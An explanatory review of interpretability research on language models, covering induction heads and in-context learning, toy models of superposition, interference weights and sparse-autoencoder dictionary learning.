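In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score, which measures how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. The model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of the language or the earlier text. When its general knowledge is damaged, the earlier text can contribute more, so the score rises even though the model is worse overall.

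The researchers also compared the effect of each ablation with that of the phase change. They recorded a model's loss on each of 10,000 tokens before and after the phase change, and took the differences as a direction of change. Removing an induction head moved the losses in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the phase change.

Ablation is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because removing a head can shift the input to an MLP layer and disrupt neurons there, even if the head did nothing important itself. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of eight small open-weight models, gives some reason for caution. Removing the strongest induction head did reduce in-context copying, but removing the MLP block in the same layer often did comparable or greater damage. In a 70-million-parameter model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the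 MLP block.

Removing a single head can also understate its importance when other heads do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a whole group of closely connected heads. The five heads in the group that met the behavioural definition accounted for only 60.8% of the model's ability to copy repeated random text, while the whole group accounted for nearly all of it. Removing any one of the other heads by itself had almost no effect. The result held in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, although in the larger ones the group could include more than half of the heads in a layer.

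Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models, and cite the cost. Running a model once takes computation proportional to its parameter count, N. They estimate that the number of heads grows as N^0.33, so testing every head costs

N × N^0.33 = N^1.33

A 1,000-fold increase in parameters, from 13 million to 13 billion, multiplies the compute needed for a full set of ablations by about 10,000. The paper's head counts imply an even steeper rise. The largest full-scale model has 1,600 heads, 50 times as many as the smallest, which has 32, so the full set would take 50,000 times as much compute. The researchers ran each test on 10,000 texts and repeated it across snapshots. Testing all 252 heads in a series of six small models at all 200 snapshots takes 50,400 ablations, and the paper reports more than 50,000 in total.

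That estimate is for testing every head separately. Removing the few heads most likely to be induction heads, all at once, from the fully trained 13-billion-parameter model would have taken very little compute by comparison, and would have tested the main claim where the evidence was weakest.

### Copying heads that also translate

For the largest model, Olsson and colleagues relied instead on examples of what individual heads do. The definition of an induction head requires only literal copying, but in-context learning includes much more. The researchers looked for heads that met the definition and also did something more abstract, and found several in the 40-layer model.

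| Head | Layer, as listed in the study | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 of 40 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 of 40 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 of 40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head worked on a sentence written in English, then French, then German. As the model produced the German, the head attended to the English and French words whose meaning should come next, skipping forward or back where the word order differed. It did not always raise the logit of the right word directly, and its copying score was low. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further.

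Chris Olah devised an artificial task for the pattern-matching head. Each line has two words and a number that depends on their categories: a month and an animal give 0, a month and a fruit give 1, a colour and an animal give 2, and a colour and a fruit give 3. When the model had to label "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to correct positions. The study's list of scores puts this head in layer 8, but its text puts it in layer 26.

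An induction head might generalise like this if earlier layers had already replaced words with more abstract representations. If "temple" and its French equivalent have similar vectors when they reach the head, the same matching step would work across languages. In the notation of the original circuit, [A\*][B\*] … [A] would lead to [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. The researchers could not trace this through the weights of such a large model. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for abstract in-context learning, but a few chosen heads are not enough to establish how much of it.

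### How the researchers graded their case

Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. These are their grades for the best evidence in each case.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
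| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" bases the "medium" grade in the bottom right corner of its evidence table on the shared timing of the phase change. It rates the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence for large models and describes the rest of that case as plausibility and analogy.

The argument for large models is by analogy, since they look like small ones on nearly every measurement. All models with more than one layer go through the phase change, form induction heads and end with a similar in-context learning score. If a different mechanism took over in larger models, there might be some sign of the switch. The researchers consider the best alternative explanation to be that the extra heads in larger models support other mechanisms that combine heads across layers. If these all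 form during the phase change, they could together contribute more than induction heads do.

A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both score about 0.4 nats, which should have raised more doubt about the score. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score covers. Few-shot learning was known to improve with size, so a score that stays the same is unlikely to be measuring it. The researchers found the constant score strange and suggested that the same improvement is harder for a large model, which starts from a lower loss.

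### What small and large models each contributed

Nearly all the causal evidence came from small models, as did the original observation. Olah first saw the bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model, then thought to ask which tokens had changed most, which led to the link with in-context learning. The 200 snapshots, the ablations, the smeared keys and the comparison with the weights were all limited to models of six layers or fewer.

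The phase change also occurred in the larger models, so it wasn't peculiar to tiny networks. The translation and pattern-matching heads came from these larger models too. Small models alone might have given the wrong impression of where induction heads form, because they form in the last layer of small attention-only models but mostly in the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models.

Without the full-scale models, the researchers would have had a well-supported result about small transformers and no direct evidence that it applied to any others. But the models they used to confirm it were well below the frontier, since even the largest had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters.

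### Ablations on open-weight models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), at the University of Amsterdam, ran the first thorough test of induction heads in few-shot learning. Their paper, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, covers two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. InternLM2-20B has more parameters than any model in Anthropic's study.

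The researchers ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 1% is about ten heads. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average on ordinary text, which disturbs the rest of the model less than setting the output to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

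The tasks used labels with no useful meaning. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" was labelled "Foo" and a random one "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". No word in the query appeared in the examples, so the model had to match categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50.

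| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

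Removing about ten heads nearly eliminated Llama's ability to learn the repetition task. The effect on InternLM2-20B was smaller but still much greater than in the control.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the repetition task, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads cut Llama's accuracy to 65.3% and InternLM's to 72.1%, close to the effect of removing the heads. This links the drop in accuracy to the induction pattern rather than to anything else the heads might do.

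Most ordinary language tasks gave a similar result, though hate-speech detection was an exception. When Llama had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores took away 63.8% of the benefit it got from ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads. The experiments show that few-shot learning on these tasks depends heavily on heads with high prefix-matching scores, but as Crosbie and Shutova note, an ablation cannot rule out other mechanisms.

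### Function-vector heads

In 2023 and 2024, two groups found another kind of head that might explain in-context learning. These heads carry a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that representation, called a function vector, to a model's activations can make the model perform the task with no useful examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 open models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

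To find function-vector heads, the researchers recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples to make the prompts uninformative, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. A head scores highly if this restores the correct answer.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. An experiment that removes the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore remove some function-vector heads as well.

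Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and doing the reverse. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing only the induction heads hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing only the function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the two effects widened as models got larger. Before this correction, the two kinds of head had mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model.

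The order was reversed on Anthropic's own measure, the in-context learning score. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement with the 2022 study, and they attribute part of it to that study's use of small attention-only models of one to three layers. This description understates the study's scope, but its ablations, the relevant comparison, did stop at six layers.

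Yin and Steinhardt's result is harder to reconcile with that of Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference to overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, since Crosbie and Shutova's experiments did not spare the latter. The tasks may matter too. When every answer is "Foo" or "Bar", the right answer is already in the prompt, and a head can find a similar example and copy its label. Copying cannot produce "Cairo" from a prompt that mentions only Athens and Beijing. Both results could therefore be correct for the tasks tested.

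### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads might be needed for a model to develop few-shot learning, even if they do little of it in the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 in the Pythia models, a family of open models with published training snapshots. That is about 2 billion tokens into training, close to Anthropic's window. Function-vector heads appear around step 16,000, and many start with high induction scores that later fade. No head that ended as an induction head had started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, and that removing induction during training would test this.

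Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that completes a pair already seen in the same text. These tokens, 31.7% of the total, stayed in the model's input, but training did not reward the model for predicting them correctly.

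This greatly reduced copying. By the end of training, the altered model's accuracy on repeated random text was 66% lower than the normal model's. Having fewer tokens in the loss didn't cause the drop. At step 5,000, the normal model scored 93.7% and the altered one 13.3%, while a third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out of the loss at random, scored 93.5%.

The altered model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks where the model has to produce an answer itself, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded examples that contained the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, this exclusion lowered the normal model's score from 39.2%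 to 4.7%, which suggests that it had mostly been copying labels.

Şahin and colleagues found that the altered model also had no phase change, as its in-context learning score never rose suddenly and got worse during training. When they calculated the score using only tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model had no sudden rise either. So the jump that Anthropic had found in every model with more than one layer came mainly from the models learning to copy. It shows up in the loss because ordinary text repeats itself so often.

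The experiment is strong evidence against the phase change as a necessary first step. Few-shot learning appeared at about the same time in both models once the researchers excluded copied answers, and function-vector heads developed without the phase change. The experiment does not show that a model could do without induction entirely, because the altered model still developed some weaker induction heads. The main results also come from a single run of each model, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

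The 2022 claim therefore holds up fairly well for what Anthropic measured. Tests on models much larger than the ones it ablated confirm that induction heads do the copying and contribute heavily to the score. But the claim is too broad as an account of how large models learn a new task from examples. The small models could not have revealed this, because the relative importance of the two kinds of head changes with size, and the two differed little in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

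The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how a model gets its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models that all apply 36 layers to each token, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. One had a standard design. Another started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, which also duplicated the induction heads that had formed early. The third ran the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, though function-vector heads remained important.

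## Superposition in networks with a handful of neurons

The superposition project began with a problem seen in larger networks. The image-recognition network InceptionV1 has curve detectors, but it also has neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons matching a single clear property seem to be rare in large language models.

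Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read a circuit from its weights. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of a vision network that detects cars by combining windows, wheels and a car body, where each connection has an obvious meaning. But if two neurons each respond to four unrelated things, the weight between them could reflect a link between any of 16 pairs of those things, or several pairs at once.

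Superposition is one explanation, which researchers studying InceptionV1 had already suggested in 2020. A layer with 500 neurons can have at most 500 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. A network could use one of these almost perpendicular directions for each feature. The features would then interfere with each other, so that when one is active, others appear slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, this interference is rare, and the benefit of representing more features may outweigh it.

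Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons, and the other raises the first neuron and lowers the second. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explainer of the 2022 paper, therefore counts polysemantic neurons only as suggestive evidence of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, separately discusses "incidental" polysemanticity, which arises by accident in training even when a layer has more than enough neurons for its features.

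Showing superposition directly requires counting the features in a layer and comparing the total with the number of dimensions. Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features, so Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data.

### A network too narrow for its data

Their main network, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), is called the ReLU output model. It works in two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

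The input x has n numbers, one for each feature, and the hidden vector h has only m. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. To rebuild that feature, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, then adds the offset and applies the ReLU. Because the network uses W both to compress the input and to rebuild it, we know which direction belongs to which feature. If the directions were all perpendicular and had length one, Wᵀ would undo W exactly.

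Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Each input number is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are independent. The researchers chose this setup to reflect their belief that most real features are absent most of the time, that features outnumber neurons, and that some features matter more than others.

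In one experiment, a network passes 20 features through 5 dimensions, and the least important feature counts about a thousandth as much as the most important. When every feature is always active, the network represents the top five in perpendicular directions and outputs the average value for the other 15. A network without the ReLU does the same however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the network stores more features as the data become sparser, by placing pairs of them in exactly opposite directions. It pairs the less important features first and gradually extends this to the most important ones.

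### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension, and is simple enough to work out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p, and when active, it takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

One option is to store both features, with weights +1 and −1 and no offsets. The hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, the first output is exactly right, and the second would be negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero, which is also right. Errors occur only when both are active. With values of 0.9 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. The squared error is always twice the square of the smaller value. For two uniform numbers, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected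 cost is

p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

The other option is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, which is p/2. The cost is then the variance of the missing feature:

p/3 − p²/4

At p = 0.1, storing both features gives a loss of 0.0033, and storing one gives a loss of 0.0308, about nine times as much. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that, storing one gives the lower loss because the features are too often active at the same time.

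The ReLU is essential here. Without it, each feature would also produce a negative value in the other's output. Even with the best offsets, the +1 and −1 arrangement would have exactly twice the loss of storing one feature, for any p.

This arithmetic follows from the definitions and is not in the 2022 paper. It holds the weights fixed, but training would adjust them. For example, making both weights slightly larger than one reduces the error when the features collide and moves the crossing point to about 0.58. Changing the offsets too would move it again.

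Training can also find a third solution. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who commented on the paper, solved the two-feature network exactly for the case without offsets. When both features are frequent and important, both weights can settle at about 1/√2, with the same sign. The network then stores the sum of the features and outputs half of it for each. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as from storing one feature and outputting the mean of the other. Without an offset, the network can't output that mean, so storing only one feature gives a higher loss of p/3.

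### The phase change

In this small case, Elhage and colleagues varied how often the features were active and how important the second was, from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. They trained ten networks for every combination, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The networks either left out the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it in the opposite direction from the first.

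The researchers call the boundaries between these outcomes phase changes. Here the term means a jump in the best solution as the data change, whereas with induction heads it meant a moment in training. In the worked example, the loss of the best solution changes smoothly as p passes the crossing point, but the second weight jumps from −1 to 0.

McGrath's exact solution shows that only some of the transitions he found are jumps. In others, the best weights change continuously, which explains a blurred region in the original map. Redwood Research replicated the map and found that it looks quite different when other activation functions replace the ReLU. Whether the boundaries are sharp therefore depends on the version of the model.

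The boundaries suggest that a network can be entirely free of superposition, not just have less of it. In the toy models, penalizing the size of the hidden activations is enough to remove superposition, but it raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected the increase to be large in a language model, where many features are extremely rare. For example, several of them thought that language models could identify them, although their names must make up less than one in a million tokens.

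### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With many identical features, the directions arrange themselves into regular shapes. The researchers trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is the direction of feature i rescaled to length one. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the bottom measures how many features share its direction. For an opposite pair, D is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The values of D clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

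| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs were the best solution over a wide range of sparsity, which geometry helps to explain. The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so when one feature is active alone, overlap between directions at least 90 degrees apart causes no error. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be that far apart, and opposite pairs reach this limit.

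Any denser arrangement must put some directions closer together. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's output. The network removes this with a negative offset and lengthens its vectors to compensate for the offset. The pentagon also depends on the features being alike. In a test with five features, each active 5% of the time, making one about 2.5 times rarer caused the network to drop it and arrange the other four as two opposite pairs.

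The number of features that fit is limited. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to

−n (1 − S) log(1 − S)

At a fixed level of sparsity, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially. If features are active 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the maximum number is between six and seven times as high.

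The researchers doubted that the shapes would carry over to real networks. They wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to their model.

### Computing with shared neurons

The ReLU output model says little about polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer has no neurons in the usual sense. Rotating all the hidden directions together would leave every output unchanged, so no single dimension has a special meaning. Elhage and colleagues needed a hidden layer with its own ReLU, and a task that required one. They chose the absolute value:

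|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Computing the absolute value of each feature exactly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. A network with three features and six neurons learned this arrangement. The researchers then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features exactly. When each feature was active 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 1%, some neurons still served one feature, while others served many. At 0.1%, all 40 were highly polysemantic. The networks were computing on overlapping features as well as storing them. The experiment can't show how much they gained, because changing the sparsity changes the task and makes the losses incomparable.

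At intermediate levels, many neurons had one strong feature and several weak ones. This resembles earlier observations of language models, in which a neuron can seem to respond to a single feature in the examples that activate it most strongly but also respond more weakly to other things.

In one network, the researchers worked out how two features, A and B, could share a neuron with little interference. The neuron's input weights were 2 for A and −½ for B, and its output weights were the reciprocals, ½ for A and 2 for B. When B is active with a negative value, the neuron adds only a quarter of B's size to A's output. When A is active with a positive value, the neuron adds four times A's size to B's output, which would be a large error. A second neuron prevents this by pushing B's output far below zero whenever A is positive, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. This circuit would be confusing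 to read one neuron at a time, because the second neuron's only function is to correct the first.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a large error. Superposition gives an attacker one way to make one. If every feature has its own dimension, the output for a feature depends only on that feature, but if features overlap, it also depends slightly on others. The attacker can then change many of those other features a little, and the effects add up.

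Elhage and colleagues tested this with changes of up to a tenth of the average length of the input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as large as the input. The researchers hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations.

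Researchers still use the toy model to study this question. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) follows the 2022 setup but creates sparsity differently, by setting every input below a threshold S to zero. Active features therefore have values between S and 1, rather than between 0 and 1. In very sparse data, they are all nearly equal in strength because S is close to 1.

### What the toy model assumes

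These experiments show that a network will use superposition if its data consist of many sparse features, but they cannot show that language consists of such features, because the researchers built the features into the data. Elhage and colleagues replied that the model's predictions agree with what people had seen in real networks. For example, sparser features should produce more polysemantic neurons, and InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, where neurons detect rarer things. This is fairly weak support, since the researchers knew about these patterns before they built the model.

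Independence is a less realistic assumption, because real features often occur together. The 2022 paper includes some experiments with correlated features. Networks used perpendicular directions for features that always appeared together, or placed them side by side when there were too few dimensions. With even fewer dimensions, a network merged two correlated features into one. Networks used opposite directions for features that never appeared together.

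Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can be useful. If the features for "snow" and "ice" tend to be active together, an overlap between their directions raises each output when it should be high anyway, and the ReLU can still remove false positives. Such overlaps produce clusters of related features and circular arrangements. Both occur in real language models, and the standard account of superposition had not explained them.

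Correlation also affects what a method for finding features should look for. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the example of "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three features share a plane, and the other two share a line perpendicular to it. A method that returns five separate directions would miss this grouping. Elhage and colleagues had found the same shape, a triangle combined with an opposite pair, with independent features, so we can't tell from the geometry alone whether a grouping is meaningful.

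The choice of loss also matters. If the loss depended only on whether the active feature had the largest output, and only one feature were active at a time, any number of features could share two dimensions without a ReLU. They could be represented as evenly spaced directions around a circle, because each direction has a larger dot product with itself than with any other direction of the same length. The 2022 loss rules this out because it also penalises the network for every absent feature that appears to be present.

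It is unclear which loss is closer to what a language model does. The model's final prediction depends on the relative sizes of the logits, which favours the version where the largest output wins. But inside the network, later layers must detect when a feature is absent, which makes the stricter loss more realistic there. The claim that superposition needs a non-linear function therefore holds for a particular task, not for neural networks in general.

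### Memorised examples

Anthropic's first follow-up, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), used the same network but trained it on fixed training sets of various sizes. The 2022 experiments had drawn new data at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise. In the follow-up, the inputs had 10,000 features, about ten of them active at a time, and the hidden layer usually had two dimensions.

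When the network was trained on few examples, the directions of the features showed no clear pattern, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. The network had memorised the examples and was treating each one as a feature. When trained on a large set, it stored five of the true features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest.

At intermediate dataset sizes, more data raised the network's loss on new inputs as the polygon of examples broke down. The loss fell once the network learned the true features. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent.

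Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced the three stages, but at different training set sizes. His networks left the memorising stage at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and learned the true features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor Anthropic could explain the difference. Jermyn also found that networks begin to learn the true features once each has appeared about ten times in the training set. For features active 0.1% of the time, that takes 10,000 examples, which is between the 5,000 and 20,000 in the two results.

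This experiment complicates the main argument for synthetic data. The researchers knew the true features of the data exactly, but when the training set was small, the network used something other than those features. This was easy to spot in two dimensions, where they could look at a plot.

The result also suggested a test that researchers can run without knowing the features, because they always know the training examples. Chris Olah tried it on a network with 512 hidden units trained to recognise handwritten digits. A few examples took up almost 100 times as much of a dimension as typical ones, and they tended to be odd-looking digits. He thought the network might have memorised them, but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

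### Superposition and scaling laws

The best-developed test on real language models came from outside Anthropic. As models get larger, their loss falls along a regular curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a version of the toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) to study whether superposition could cause this pattern. They gave the features different frequencies and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights.

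With little superposition, the network stores only the most common features. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the features it leaves out:

L = (4/3) Σ p_i, summed over the missing features

How quickly the loss falls as the network widens depends on how often each feature appears in the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. For other frequency patterns, the loss may not follow a power law.

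With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from overlap. For ν directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

When m dimensions hold many more than m directions, the lower bound on the largest overlap between any two directions is close to 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. With 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, as in Anthropic's 2021 networks, the bound is about 0.036, so the closest directions could be almost 88 degrees apart.

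Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. They found that the models showed strong superposition and that loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width, as the toy model predicts.

The superposition in this result is not very surprising, because a language model needs a vector for each of its tokens and has far more tokens than dimensions. The match with the scaling law is more informative, because the toy model could have predicted the wrong rate. But it is indirect evidence, because several other theories also predict power laws. Liu and colleagues left the transformer layers out of their toy model, so we can learn little from the result about polysemantic neurons in MLP layers, which were the original puzzle.

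### Returning to toys after Claude

By 2025, Anthropic had applied its methods to production models, but it went back to the 2022 network when it ran into a new problem. When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Even if researchers identify every feature correctly, some of the connections they calculate will be interference weights, which are by-products of the compression. In the production model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers noticed many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no proof.

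*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterprets the ReLU output model. The model's task is to copy each feature to the output, so the ideal table of connections, WᵀW, has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any nonzero value off the diagonal is interference. The researchers trained two networks from different random starting points to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real connections agreed between the two networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in the one-layer language model it studied in 2023.

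In this simple network, real connections are larger than interference, so a size threshold would separate them. The two are harder to separate in real models, so Olah and colleagues built a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions that has to apply a more complicated set of connections than plain copying. In that version, the real connections and the interference overlapped in size.

The toy networks let the researchers check shortcuts for identifying interference weights against a known answer. The reliable way to identify one is to remove it and see whether the loss rises, but the number of connections to test grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic was by then extracting tens of millions of features from a model, and ten million features would give 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues tested measures that needed less compute, such as a connection's average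 effect, and found some of them promising. They presented the note as preliminary and said much more toy-model work remained.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) took the next step in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* by training a one-layer transformer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a sparser, more interpretable stand-in and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which expanded the model to about 331 million weights.

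In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from input to output, the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, and the model works because other paths outweigh it. The direct path is the same kind of token-pair table that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, compressed to 256 dimensions. The weight connects two ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain it. Turner and colleagues believe it is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

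Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, but a person still could not read the model that remained. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, which implies more than 100 million helpful weights in a one-layer model.

Turner and colleagues chose a tiny model partly because their most accurate tests take too much compute to run on a large one. Even on the tiny model, measuring the effect of every weight on the loss would have taken too much compute.

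## Dictionary learning, from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers use dictionary learning to try to recover a language model's features from its activations alone, without knowing the true features in advance as they did with the synthetic networks. Anthropic applied the method first to a one-layer transformer and later to a production model, so this work shows roughly when the company's resources started to matter.

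### Unpacking a compressed vector

The toy network squeezed a long list of features into a short vector. A sparse autoencoder starts with the short vector, expands it into a long list and then squeezes it back. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, an activation vector x goes through two stages:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder subtracts an offset from x, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per feature in the dictionary, and adds a second offset. The ReLU then produces f, a long list of non-negative feature activations. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a column of W_d, and adds up the results to rebuild x.

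Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the activations in f, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every column of W_d must have length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) equals both 0.6a + 0.8b and c. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has a penalty of 1.4λ and the second only λ, so training pushes the dictionary toward using the single feature. This makes sense if most features are absent most of the time,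 which was also the condition for superposition in the toy networks.

The encoder has to output 0 for both a and b in this example. If it only measured how far the activation points along each direction, it would output 0.6 for a and 0.8 for b. Encoder weights of (1, −0.75) for a give 0 for this activation and still give 1 when the activation is a itself. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder have different weights, and found that the encoder's weights for similar features did point further apart.

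Anthropic tried several stronger algorithms for dictionary learning but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets. The researchers also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access. An autoencoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the model is.

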